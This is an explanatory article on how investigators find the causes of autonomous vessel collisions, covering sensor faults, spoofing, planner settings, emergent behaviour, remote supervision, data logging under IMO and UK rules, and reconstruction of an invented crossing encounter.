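# Finding the cause of an autonomous vessel accident: sensor faults, spoofing, flawed objectives, emergent behaviour and supervision

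## How an autonomous vessel decides, and why its failures are hard to explain

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat that can carry out some or all of its navigation without a person deciding each action. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, which covers everything from automated ships that still carry a crew to ships whose software makes the decisions. In May 2026 the agency adopted the first global safety code for them. According to IMO (2026), the code applies to large cargo ships in international trade and stays voluntary for at least two years from 1 July 2026. Many autonomous craft are far smaller, and many are uncrewed, meaning that nobody is aboard. An uncrewed vessel's software doesn't necessarily make decisions, since a person ashore may be steering or the boat may be following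 preset waypoints.

After a collision between two ordinary ships, an investigator can ask the officer on watch what he saw and what he meant to do. With an autonomous vessel, the investigator has its track and whatever data its makers chose to store. The track shows when the vessel turned but rarely why it did not turn sooner, because many separate steps lie between sensing the surroundings and moving the rudder.

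### From sensor to rudder

Those steps make up the control stack. Engineers wrote the rules for some of them, while others are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Learned or written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, radar echoes, radio messages | Images, echoes, reported positions | Mostly hardware |
| Detection | Images and echoes | Objects, each with a bearing or a place in the image | Learned for cameras, mostly written for radar |
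| Tracking | Detections over time, radio reports | One track per object | Mostly written |
| Classification | Image of the object, its track | A label such as "motor boat" or "buoy" | Usually learned |
| Planning | Tracks, labels, route, chart | A course and speed | Either, or a mixture |
| Control | The chosen course and speed | Rudder angle and engine power | Usually written |

No single sensor is enough at sea. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares seven sensors. An ordinary camera gives a detailed picture but loses it in haze, rain, darkness and glare. Radar measures distance and bearing at long range in most weather, but waves also return echoes (sea clutter), and its bearings are coarse, to about half a degree or one degree even on the X-band sets that pick out small craft. Ships broadcast their identity,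 position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). Because the positions come from satellite positioning (GNSS, of which GPS is one), they are good to roughly 10 metres. But AIS relies on ships to report themselves, so a ship can switch it off, and it can carry false signals.

Tracking joins these scraps into tracks, a track being the system's running estimate of one object's position, course and speed. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, describe a shipboard system in which most of this work is hand-written mathematics. NavEYE takes each possible pairing of an AIS report with a radar object and measures their disagreement, counting every difference in units of its expected error σ:

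D = √[(Δlatitude/σ₁)² + (Δlongitude/σ₂)² + (Δspeed/σ₃)² + (Δcourse/σ₄)²]

Pairs whose D exceeds a fixed gate cannot match. An assignment algorithm picks the one-to-one matching of the remaining pairs with the least total disagreement. The system then merges each matched pair into one track, using weights that depend on distance because radar's position error grows with range while the AIS error stays roughly constant. It adds camera detections last, matching them by bearing and distance.

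Tracking another vessel's movements takes time. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) describes a sea trial in which the tracking system registered a passenger ferry's manoeuvre only after a delay, caused by the radar's limited sample rate and the tracker's lag.

Planners differ more than any other part of the stack. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built from written rules and tested in simulation. For each nearby vessel, it computes the smallest distance the two will reach on their present courses and speeds (the closest point of approach, or CPA) and the time until then (TCPA). It treats the vessel as a conflict only if both figures fall below preset thresholds. The planner then rules out every velocity that would lead to a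 collision or is on the wrong side under the collision regulations, and picks the remaining velocity closest to the planned one. If none remains, it orders a stop.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, trained a planner instead. Every five seconds, a neural network receives the bearing and distance of the next waypoint and the position, relative speed, CPA and TCPA of each other ship, and it returns a rudder angle. The network learned when to turn by trial and error, using scores from simulated encounters with up to six ships. It earned 0.20 points per step for pointing straight at the waypoint and about 0.18 for pointing 30 degrees off it. It lost at least 0.5 points when another ship moved deeper into an exclusive zone around the vessel. The balance between these scores determines when the vessel turns, as a written rule does in the other design.

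The last stage is the most conventional. For *milliAmpere*, a prototype passenger ferry in Trondheim, *Trajectory Planning and Control for Automatic Docking of ASVs with Full-Scale Experiments* (2020) lists a controller that follows a given trajectory and a module that divides the thrust.

People usually monitor or control the vessel from a remote operations centre. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) separates remote control, where the operator drives the vessel in real time, from remote supervision, where the operator watches and steps in only when needed. In some arrangements the supervisor stays on standby until the system signals that it needs help. Under the new IMO code the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous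 ships with first global safety code* (2026).

### What the rules ask of the vessel

An investigator needs a standard for judging the vessel's conduct, and the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, provide one. The text in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* contains no exception for software.

Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and every other suitable means. Under Rule 7, risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, or if there is any doubt, and nobody may assume otherwise from scanty radar information. Rule 6 warns that radar may miss small craft at an adequate range. It is therefore a weak defence to say that the radar showed nothing if the vessel was relying on it to detect a motor boat.

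Once there is a risk of collision, Rule 8 calls for action in ample time and a change of course or speed large enough for the other vessel to notice, rather than a string of small corrections. When two power-driven vessels cross, Rule 15 requires the vessel with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side to keep out of the way and, where it can, avoid passing ahead. Rule 16 requires this give-way vessel to act early and substantially.

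Under Rule 17, the other vessel must at first hold its course and speed. It may act once the give-way vessel is plainly failing to, and must act when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone.

Rule 18 requires a power-driven vessel to keep clear of sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing and some others. If the system mislabels another vessel, it can apply the wrong duty even when it tracks that vessel perfectly.

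The rule doesn't give numbers for "ample time", "early" and "substantial", so a programmer has to choose them. A TCPA threshold, like the one in Patil and colleagues' planner, turns a phrase written for seafarers into a number of seconds. An investigator may find that the software followed its settings but that those settings were a poor interpretation of the rule.

### One collision, six explanations

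The example used throughout is an invented collision. An autonomous vessel is heading north at 12 knots in open water and good visibility. A motor boat is heading west at 8 knots and crosses from the vessel's starboard side. Neither changes course, so the boat stays on a steady bearing, about 34 degrees to the right of the bow. Under Rule 15 the vessel must give way. It holds its course until 25 seconds before impact, then turns too late to avoid the boat. A turn 60 seconds before impact would have cleared the boat, so an investigator needs to explain why the vessel held its course for another 35 seconds.

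The sensors may have been at fault. Dried salt on the camera lens, a low sun, and sea clutter that hides the boat's small radar echo can leave the vessel without a useful measurement until the boat is close. This is sensor degradation, a loss of quality in the measurement itself, and the software may have processed the data it received correctly.

Alternatively, the lens may have been clean and the image sharp, but the camera's neural network labelled the boat a buoy. The planner would then calculate a comfortable passing distance from a fixed object to the right and continue until the network changed the label at close range. This is a misperception, which is a wrong detection or label from an adequate measurement.

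A false AIS report could have the same effect. Suppose the report places the boat far enough behind its true position that it seems due to pass safely astern, but close enough to the radar echo to get through the matching gate. In a system with weights like those of NavEYE, AIS has the most weight at long range. As the boat closes, radar gains weight and the track moves to the boat's true position, but only 25 seconds before impact, when it is too late for a turn to clear the boat. If somebody sent the report on purpose, it is spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver accepts as real. A broken GNSS receiver aboard the boat could produce the same message by accident.

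In the next version, everything up to the planner works. The track and label are right, but the planner holds its course because its settings favour doing so. In a planner with written rules, a TCPA threshold of 25 seconds is enough to cause this. In a learned planner, the cause can be the discount factor, which sets how quickly future penalties lose weight in training. At a factor of 0.7 per five-second step, a collision 60 seconds away carries just over 1 per cent of its full penalty, and one 25 seconds away carries about 17 per cent. A flawed objective is a cost function, reward or rule setting that makes the dangerous action score better than the safe one.

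An accident can also happen when no single part was wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that when a track loses one of its two sources, existing systems often replace the merged estimate with the remaining source, which can make position, speed and course jump. Such a tracker might feed a planner that waits for a track to be steady for ten seconds before it acts, a sensible precaution because Rule 8 discourages repeated small alterations. If the boat's echo fades in and out among the waves, the estimated course jumps at each switch and the ten-second wait restarts. Both the tracker and the planner meet their specifications. This is emergent behaviour, a harmful result of interaction between components, or between vessels, that each behaved as specified.

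In the sixth explanation, the software detects the conflict but cannot settle on a manoeuvre, so it alerts the remote operations centre and holds its course while it waits for someone to take over. The operator ignores the alert, perhaps because forty others that shift needed no action. At 25 seconds an emergency routine turns the vessel. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that human error accounts for 89 to 96 per cent of collisions. Those estimates come from crewed ships, so they are a poor reason to stop investigating once the log shows an operator was involved, though investigators may be tempted to.

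### Where causal opacity comes from

All six versions leave the same line on the chart. That is causal opacity: the available evidence about a failure fits several different causes.

Writing on autonomous ships mostly addresses a narrower problem, that the neural network is a "black box". Zhang and colleagues worry that neither remote operators nor nearby seafarers can understand or predict what such a network will do. Yoshioka and Hashimoto say that collision-avoidance AI cannot be used at sea until the problem is solved. The worry is fair, because training produces weights, often millions of numbers, and none of them states a rule such as "give way to a boat on the starboard side". An investigator therefore cannot read them to check whether that rule is missing.

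Yoshioka and Hashimoto address this by splitting up the critic, the network that estimates during training how good an action is, so that it gives a separate danger score for each nearby ship. This helps, but a different network, the actor, picks the rudder angle. The actor was trained using the critic's scores but does not calculate them when it picks an angle, so a danger score can be correct even when the rudder angle is wrong.

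Causal opacity can remain even when the software is readable. Every rule in Patil and colleagues' planner is written down, but if nobody stored the tracks that went into it, nobody can tell whether a late turn came from bad tracks or a bad threshold. Vessels often do not keep such intermediate outputs, partly because of the volume of data. One high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second produces around 190 megabytes every second before compression. Designers save space by keeping the final commands and discarding most of the data that led to them.

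Running the software again may not settle the cause either. Parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get a sum that differs in the last digits. Messages between modules arrive a few milliseconds earlier or later than they did on the day, and some planners draw candidate manoeuvres at random. These differences usually don't matter, but in an encounter close to a decision threshold they can change when or where the vessel turns.

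The camera software may also come from one company, the radar tracker from another and the planner from a third, each with its own log format, clock and trade secrets. Each supplier can show that its module met the specification, and in the case of the jumping track they would all be right.

### Causes that compete and causes that combine

Only some of the six explanations exclude one another, so proving one does not always rule out the rest. For a single camera image, degradation and misperception are mutually exclusive by definition, because the image either was good enough to show the boat or was not. Deciding what counts as good enough is hard, since one detector may find the boat in a hazy image while another misses it. The planner's input separates the explanations more clearly. If a correct track and label reached the planner steadily from 60 seconds before impact, then salt, mislabelling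 and false AIS reports cannot explain why it waited.

A bad track at the planner's input shows that something upstream failed, but it does not rule out a fault in the planner's own settings.

Other causes lead to an accident only in combination. Salt on the lens or a false AIS report may be harmless alone, because the other source still shows the boat, but together they hide it. The ignored alert is never the only cause, because something else must have put the vessel on a collision course or left it there. The people in the motor boat may also be part of the explanation, given what Rule 17 required of them in the last half minute.

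The hardest combination to explain is two faults that would each have caused the collision on its own. Suppose the camera network classified the boat as a buoy until 25 seconds before impact, and the planner's TCPA threshold was also 25 seconds. If only one fault were corrected, the vessel would still turn too late. An investigator who asks of each fault whether the collision would have happened without it gets "yes" both times, and could clear both.

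## Preserving the records that separate one cause from another

Of the two faults in that last example, the buoy label appears in the camera network's output and the 25-second threshold appears in the planner's settings. An investigator who has only the vessel's track can't identify either fault, but one who also has both of these records can see that either fault would have been enough on its own.

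How hard it is to find the cause of an accident depends partly on which records people saved. Designers decide much of this before the vessel sails, when they choose what it stores, and the owner decides the rest in the hours after the accident.

### What each record can separate

The most useful records show what data passed from each stage of the control stack to the next. If a stage received good data and produced bad data, the problem started in that stage. The table applies this test to the invented collision.

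| Record | Causes it can separate | What to look for in the invented collision |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data: images, radar echoes, AIS messages as received | Sensor degradation from misperception | Whether a person can find the boat in the image from 60 seconds before impact |
| Detections with confidence scores, including rejected ones | Misperception from a tracking fault | The label "buoy", or a correct label with a score too low to count |
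| Tracks, with the weight given to each source | A false AIS report or a jumping track from a fault in the planner | Whether the boat's track was in the right place and held steady |
| Candidate plans with their costs | A flawed objective from a bad picture of the surroundings | Whether the planner considered an early turn, and why that turn lost |
| Commands to rudder and engine, with the response | A late decision from a mechanical failure | The delay between the order and the rudder's movement |
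| Model and configuration versions | A fault in the software that sailed from one in another version | The TCPA threshold in force that day |
| Operator screens and commands | An ignored alert from one that never appeared | What was on the screen 60 seconds before impact |
| Link quality: delay, lost messages, outages | An operator's inaction from a communications failure | When the alert reached the remote operations centre |
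| Receiver-level GNSS data: signal strength and timing for each satellite | Spoofing from jamming or a broken receiver | Whether false satellite signals reached the vessel as well as the boat |

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a network attaches to each detection, and the system discards detections below a set level. Suppose the network detected the motor boat with a score of 0.4, but the system discarded anything under 0.5. The vessel would behave exactly as if the network had not detected the boat. Lowering the cut-off might fix the first problem, whereas a network that detected nothing may need retraining. Investigators can tell the two cases apart only if the system keeps rejected detections, which a designer might naturally choose to delete.

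Rejected plans also need to be recorded, because the chosen plan shows only that the vessel held its course, which the investigator already knew. The rejected plans might show that a 40-degree turn to starboard came a close second because of the penalty for leaving the route. A learned planner like Yoshioka and Hashimoto's returns a single rudder angle, so it has no rejected plans to save. The best substitute is an exact copy of the network's inputs at each step, which someone can feed in again.

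The GNSS row matters even though the false position in the example came from the boat. If somebody was broadcasting false satellite signals across the area, the boat's AIS set may have been working correctly but transmitting a wrong position from its receiver. The vessel's own receiver could hold evidence of this if it stored the satellite measurements needed for the later signal tests, as well as the position calculated from them.

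### What disappears first

After an accident, investigators should save records in the order they will be lost, which has little to do with their importance. Logs still in a computer's working memory are lost when the power is cut, so shutting the computer down as a precaution can destroy the record of the last minutes before impact. If the vessel is safe, a technician should copy the memory before switching anything off. Recorders left running will overwrite earlier data with footage of the vessel being towed back.

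Salt on a camera lens is also a record, but rain or a hose will wash it off. Someone should photograph the lens, and ideally swab it, before the vessel moves.

Other parties hold some of the records. The satellite company has its own log of the link, shore stations may have received both vessels' AIS messages, and the motor boat's chart plotter or a passenger's phone may have recorded its real course. What the operator saw on screen at the remote operations centre is easily lost, because many display programs redraw the picture without storing it. A record of those screens would help establish whether anyone was watching, which was the issue on Lake Erie. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that US investigators found an uncrewed research vessel lacked proper monitoring.

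### How much there is to store

Images take up most of the space. Six cameras, each recording video compressed to 20 megabits a second, together produce 120 megabits (15 megabytes) a second. That is about 1.3 terabytes a day, or 39 terabytes over 30 days. Two or three large hard disks can hold this much, though it is harder to find room and power for them on a small boat than on a cargo ship.

Compression at that rate keeps roughly one byte in 76 from a high-definition colour camera. It discards fine detail, which is most of what the camera records of a distant boat. In a high-definition image that spans 60 degrees, a six-metre boat side-on at one nautical mile is about five pixels wide. An investigator who runs the compressed video through the network again may therefore get a different result from the vessel's. One compromise is to keep compressed video for 30 days and uncompressed images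 for only the last half hour, which take up about 2 terabytes for six cameras.

The intermediate outputs take up far less space than the video. Suppose the tracker follows 50 objects and updates each ten times a second, using 200 bytes per update, while the planner scores 200 candidate plans every second, with ten four-byte cost figures for each. Together they produce about 280 gigabytes in 30 days, less than 1 per cent of the video. Saving space is a fair reason to delete raw images, but it doesn't justify deleting the tracks and costs, which are much smaller and help distinguish between more of the possible causes.

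Designers may save space by recording in detail only when an alarm goes off. This works for faults the system notices, but in the misperception version of the collision, the system detects nothing wrong until the label changes 25 seconds before impact. If the recorder saves everything from ten seconds before the alarm, the recording starts 35 seconds before impact. It misses the moment when a turn would have cleared the boat, which came 25 seconds before the recording starts. The recording shows only the network correcting its label and the vessel turning promptly, so the software appears to have performed well.

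A five-minute buffer would fix that case, but it doesn't help if no alarm goes off before the impact, as when salt on the cameras hides the boat. An accelerometer can trigger recording without depending on the cameras, but a large vessel may run down a small boat without much of a jolt. The first news may then be a coastguard call several hours later, and only continuous recording helps in that situation. Recordings made on alarm also leave out the uneventful hours, which an investigator needs to learn whether the network misclassifies boats as buoys every day or did so once.

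### What a ship's recorder keeps

Shipping already has a counterpart to the aircraft "black box" in the voyage data recorder (VDR), which keeps a protected record of navigation data and bridge audio. The IMO adopted the current performance standard, resolution MSC.333(90), in 2012 for recorders installed from July 2014. The Liberia Maritime Authority reprints the standard in a notice to shipowners, *Voyage Data Recorder, SVDR and Casualty Investigations* (2018).

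Under the standard, a voyage data recorder (VDR) records the date and time, position, speed, heading and depth. It also records bridge and VHF radio conversations, the main radar and electronic chart displays, the main alarms, all AIS data, and rudder and engine orders and the responses to them. The data is stored in three places: a fixed capsule built to survive fire and sinking to the sea floor, a capsule that floats free if the ship sinks, and a long-term store inside the ship. The two capsules must hold at least the last 48 hours of data and the long-term store at least the last 30 days, after which new data may replace old. If the ship loses all power, the VDR continues to record only bridge audio for two hours.

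This list works well for a ship with officers on the bridge. It covers what the ship did and what the crew could see, and investigators can get the reasons from the bridge audio and the officers' memories. On an uncrewed vessel, there is no bridge conversation to record. The standard does not require camera images, detections, confidence scores, candidate plans or measurements of link quality. The recorder saves a copy of the radar display but not the original echoes, so investigators cannot run them through the tracker again. It saves the GNSS receiver's calculated position and status, but not the underlying satellite measurements. It must also record the type and version number of each connected sensor, but need not record the version of the software that interprets the sensor's output.

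The standard allows owners to record additional items as long as doing so does not compromise the required ones. A manufacturer may therefore add tracks and costs but is not required to.

Many ships have no VDR. The Maritime Executive's *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision Finds Vessels Did Not Follow Safety* (2026) describes the loss of the cargo ship *Verity*, which sank with five of its crew after a collision in the North Sea. *Verity* did not have to carry a VDR because of its age and size. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) reconstructed many of the actions and conversations. Even though the other ship had a human watchkeeper, the MAIB could not fully explore that person's reasoning, partly because of restrictions on interviews. It recommended that the Isle of Man's ship registry propose wider VDR requirements to the IMO.

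### What the new international code adds

On paper, the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), resolution MSC.595(111), goes further than the VDR standard. It applies the VDR requirements to every ship it covers and adds provisions on data logging. Systems should support incident analysis, and owners should store the data for at least 30 days and hand it to investigators on request. The data should have "appropriate detail to restore a complete record" of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decision-making. Remote operations centres should keep their own data in tamper-proof storage.

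A generous reading of "a complete record" of automated decision-making includes the detections, tracks and plans in the table, but IMO does not list them. The phrase "appropriate detail" leaves the choice to the designer and the flag State (the country where the ship is registered). A log entry such as "collision avoidance active, course held" also records a decision, but without the data behind it. For performance standards, a footnote to the logging provisions cites the 2012 VDR resolution and its companion technical standard, so the only detailed list is the one for ships with people on the bridge.

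The provisions on transparency and explainability are looser still. Transparency in system design gets one sentence. On explainability, IMO wants software to be explainable at all stages of its life and for all decision-making processes, by which it means that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. That would help an investigator learn how a network was developed, but IMO does not specify how to explain a particular decision, such as holding course for 35 seconds too long. The accountability provision may prove more practical. Under it, software should be auditable and traceable to the organisations that developed, deployed or operated it, so the investigator would at least know whom to ask.

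These provisions cover few of the craft now at sea. The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), and excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. The IMO's resolution only invites governments to apply the code to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

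The code is also still voluntary, and IMO (2026) plans an "experience-building phase" before writing a binding version. Work on that version is due in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session* records the view of some delegations that substantial new matters should wait for the experience-building phase. Those matters would presumably include a precise list of what to log.

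The same committee will take the next step at its session from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so there is no outcome as of early December. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise a framework for countries to submit data on how the code works in practice. Logs of real accidents would be a sensible part of that data.

### What British operators are advised to record

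The UK has a more specific list for small uncrewed vessels, although it is also advice. An annex to Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice*, now in its seventh version, lists the suggested minimum records for the vessel and its remote control centre.

Much of the list follows the VDR standard, with additions for remote control. The vessel and the centre should both record which centre has control, every handover, and the images on the operators' displays. The centre should also film the operator's station and record discussions about the vessel. Both should log when each rudder or engine command is sent, received, carried out, and confirmed back to the centre. Link quality is not on the list, but an investigator could work out the delay from those times if the clocks are synchronised.

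Maritime UK suggests storing 30 days of data, with 48 hours in the protected capsules, and encourages operators to keep a full history. Operators should have a procedure for securing the data after an accident and getting it to the flag State within 48 hours.

The annex omits detections, tracks, candidate plans and model versions, except for whatever appears on a recorded display. It suits a boat that somebody steers from shore, because it covers what the operator saw and ordered. For a boat that makes its own decisions, investigators would also need records from the middle of the control stack to distinguish between four of the six explanations for the invented collision (misperception, a false AIS report, a flawed objective and emergent behaviour).

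### The collision of *Iceni Legend* and X18

Even a good recorder is of little use if it sinks with the vessel and nobody recovers it. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) describes a collision between a crew transfer vessel, *Iceni Legend*, and the uncrewed survey vessel X18 at 12:13 on 19 September 2025, in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. *Iceni Legend* was 22.4 metres long and was on its way to a wind turbine with six people aboard. X18 was 4.58 metres long and was carrying out an underwater survey. The sky was clear, the sun low and the swell half a metre. Nobody was hurt, and *Iceni Legend* returned to port with a damaged bow. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck.

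*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, published by the confidential incident reporting programme CHIRP, probably describes the same accident, though it names neither vessel. According to CHIRP, the crew transfer vessel was heading into bright sunlight reflected off the water, and its crew did not see the low craft ahead. CHIRP names this as the primary cause and questions whether the crew kept a proper watch on radar and AIS.

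That may well be right, but it explains only half of the encounter. Neither account says whether X18's sensors picked up a vessel nearly five times its length, whether a person or software was steering, or whether either tried to get out of the way. *Iceni Legend* was hit on the port bow and X18 on the starboard side, which fits a crossing in which X18 had the other vessel to starboard and had to give way under Rule 15. The damage also fits *Iceni Legend* overtaking, in which case *Iceni Legend* had to give way. The duties change again if a survey vessel is signalling restricted ability to manoeuvre. A few minutes of recorded courses and signals would probably show which of these happened, but the damage alone cannot.

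Any data that X18 stored only on board sank with it. Anything it sent ashore should survive, along with any data from *Iceni Legend*'s equipment, but the interim report does not list the records that investigators obtained. In September 2026 MAIB said its investigation was complete. It was preparing a draft report, which will go to the parties involved for a 30-day consultation before publication.

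At the rates assumed earlier, tracks and costs need under 1 megabit a second, so a vessel with a decent satellite connection could send them ashore as it goes. Six video streams need 120 megabits a second. If a small boat sends its tracks and plans home continuously, investigators could still have most of the records from the middle of the stack even if the hull and cameras are lost.

### Clocks that disagree

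An investigator has to put the records from different machines on one timeline. In the invented collision, suppose the vessel's alert reached the remote operations centre 60 seconds before impact and the operator ignored it. The vessel's clock is 35 seconds slow, while the centre's is correct. An investigator who takes the time of impact from the vessel and the time of the alert from the centre will conclude that the alert came 25 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it, and will wrongly blame the software instead of the operator.

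Ships usually get their time from GNSS, so spoofing can corrupt timestamps as well as positions. If every device on board accepts the false time, the ship's logs agree with each other but not with records kept on shore. If only some devices accept it, the ship's logs disagree with each other, and a tracker that worked correctly can appear to have reacted before the radar detected anything.

The VDR standard in the Liberia Maritime Authority's notice requires an external time source, an internal clock as backup and a note of which was in use. This record shows when the external signal was lost, but not when it was false, because a false signal looks valid. A better safeguard is to log, beside each timestamp, a counter that starts when the computer does and takes no outside correction. If the satellite time jumps by 35 seconds while the counter advances by one second, investigators can see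 the jump. They can also line up logs by an event recorded in several of them, such as an impact picked up by a microphone and an accelerometer, or an AIS message that a shore station also received.

### Versions, tampering and trade secrets

Software that updates over the air may have changed by the time an investigator boards the vessel. A supplier who raises the TCPA threshold from 25 seconds to 90 the morning after the collision makes the next voyage safer, but destroys evidence if no copy of the old settings remains. Investigators should therefore call every supplier early and ask them to freeze updates and suspend their own remote access. The IMO calls for an additional survey after major software changes, so there should be a trace that something changed, but the survey provisions do not require anyone to keep the old version.

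A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the number. If the vessel logs the hashes of its network weights, thresholds and camera calibration each time it starts, an investigator can check whether the copies in the supplier's archive are the ones that were running.

Hashes can also expose tampering with the log itself. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

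hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Anyone who alters or removes an entry has to recalculate every later hash. An owner with full control of the log could do that, so the vessel should send the latest hash to an outside party every few minutes. This precaution is reasonable because the first person to handle the evidence usually has a stake in the result. Under the IMO guidelines that the Liberia Maritime Authority reprints, the shipowner owns the VDR and its data and must ensure they are preserved, since an investigator is unlikely to arrive in time. The investigator then takes custody of the original. VDRs must resist changes and record any attempt to interfere, but this protects only the data they hold. An intact hash chain can also contain false data, such as a false GNSS position that was logged and never altered.

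Trade secrets are the last obstacle. They are a manageable problem for recorded data, because the VDR standard requires software that converts proprietary formats into open ones. Maritime UK asks for the same, plus replay software without a licence fee. An investigator can therefore read a confidence score, but has to run the network to find out why it gave that score. The shipowner often has only a licence to use the network. The supplier owns the weights, source code and training data, and may not want a rival's expert to examine them.

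UK law generally keeps MAIB's reports out of court cases about liability, which removes one reason for a supplier to refuse access to its model. A contract can deal with the other reasons in advance. The supplier can deposit a copy of each release with a third party, which hands it over only after an accident. Or the supplier can keep the model and run it in front of the investigator, who brings the inputs and checks the model's hash before the run.

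## Rebuilding the encounter and replaying it with one thing changed

Running a supplier's model on saved inputs shows what the vessel calculated. To judge whether the calculation was right, an investigator needs to know where both craft actually were. The vessel's own log isn't enough to establish this, because a false position or a wrong label looks normal in it. So the investigator builds a separate account of the encounter from outside sources and compares the vessel's data with it. The investigator can then re-run the encounter to see which changes would have prevented the collision.

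### A timeline from outside the vessel

Norwegian investigators had to rebuild an encounter between two crewed ships after the frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the oil tanker *Sola TS* on 8 November 2018 in the Hjeltefjord, north-west of Bergen. The frigate was receiving AIS signals but not sending any, and it had no voyage data recorder, which hampered the reconstruction, according to Naval Technology. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) nevertheless gives the time of impact as 04:01:15. Investigators combined radar and radio recordings from the traffic centre ashore, the coastal authority's AIS log, electronic data from both ships, and interviews with both crews, the pilot and the traffic operators. They also made an observation voyage with *Sola TS* and a sister ship of the frigate.

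The seven people on the frigate's bridge thought the tanker was a stationary object, much the same mistake as a camera network labelling a motor boat a buoy. gCaptain's *KNM Helge Ingstad sinking* explains that the tanker's lights had shown little relative movement since it left the quay, and that its deck lights hid its navigation lights. The crew refused a request to turn to starboard because they believed the turn would take them straight into the object. Shore data showed that the tanker was making seven knots and transmitting its position, speed and heading, as The Maritime Executive reports in *Wrecked Frigate's Crew Thought Tanker Was Fixed Object*.

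For the invented collision, shore radar would be the best outside source, because it measures both craft without relying on anything they transmit. Shore AIS receivers record what the boat broadcast, which may be false, so the investigator should check it against the radar. The boat's chart plotter may hold a more detailed track. Weather records give the wave height, which affects radar clutter, and an almanac gives the sun's position to a fraction of a degree. People on the boat can say whether they changed course or speed, but their estimates of times and distances will probably be rough.

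Two sources may agree because they share an error. If the boat's chart plotter and AIS set use the same GNSS receiver, a fault in the receiver gives both the same false position. The investigator should count the two positions as one measurement.

The investigator next has to put every source on one clock. Suppose the vessel's clock was 34 seconds slow when the vessel and a shore station received the same AIS message, and 35 seconds slow at the impact 40 minutes later. Interpolating between the two events corrects every log entry between them to within about a second, and a third shared event would check the result. If the logs have no event in common, the investigator can slide the vessel's track along the shore radar's track until they fit. This works well for a turn but badly for a straight course at constant speed, where a clock error looks like a position error along the track. At 12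 knots the vessel covers 6.2 metres a second, so an error of five seconds misplaces it by 31 metres, which may be the difference between a collision and a near miss.

### How close and how soon

With both tracks on one clock, the investigator can calculate the true CPA and TCPA at any moment. Let **r** be the boat's position relative to the vessel and **v** its velocity relative to the vessel, each with an east part and a north part. Then:

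TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

The dot means multiplying the two east parts, multiplying the two north parts, and adding the results. The upright bars mean the length of the arrow.

At 300 seconds before impact, the boat is 0.667 nautical miles east and 1.000 nautical mile north of the vessel, a range of 1.20 nautical miles. The boat moves west at 8 knots and the vessel north at 12, so the boat's velocity relative to the vessel is −8 knots east and −12 knots north, a speed of 14.4 knots. The dot product of the relative position and relative velocity is −5.33 − 12 = −17.33. Dividing 17.33 by 208, the square of the relative speed, gives the time to closest approach, 0.0833 hours or 300 seconds. In that time the relative motion closes the entire separation, so the CPA is zero and stays zero as long as neither craft changes course or speed.

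Now the investigator opens the vessel's log. At 300 seconds the planner's predicted miss distance was over 1,200 metres. The camera network had labelled the boat a buoy, and this planner treats every buoy as fixed. It left out the boat's 8 knots and used only the vessel's own motion, so the predicted miss was simply the boat's distance to the right of the vessel's path. The boat was closing that distance at 8 knots, which is 4.1 metres a second:

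predicted miss = 4.1 m/s × seconds left

| Seconds before impact | Range | True CPA | Miss distance the planner predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,226 m | 0 | 1,235 m |
| 120 | 890 m | 0 | 494 m |
| 90 | 668 m | 0 | 370 m |
| 60 | 445 m | 0 | 247 m |
| 40 | 297 m | 0 | 165 m |
| 25 | 185 m | 0 | 103 m |

In this version of the collision, the planner changes course once the predicted miss has stayed below 165 metres for 15 seconds and the TCPA is below 90 seconds. The 15-second wait prevents the vessel from turning in response to every brief fluctuation in the data. The predicted miss fell below 165 metres only 40 seconds before impact, so the planner ordered the turn 25 seconds before impact. By then the network had corrected its label, and the vessel correctly turned to starboard, but too late to avoid the collision.

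The planner's time to closest point of approach (TCPA) gave no warning of the error because it was correct all along. A real buoy in the boat's position would have been abeam (directly to the side) at the same moment as the boat hit the vessel. The predicted passing distance, however, shrank by about four metres every second for minutes, whereas the distance from a fixed object stays constant if the vessel holds a straight course. A simple check on that trend could have shown, long before the collision, that the boat was wrongly labelled as a buoy.

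### The first wrong value

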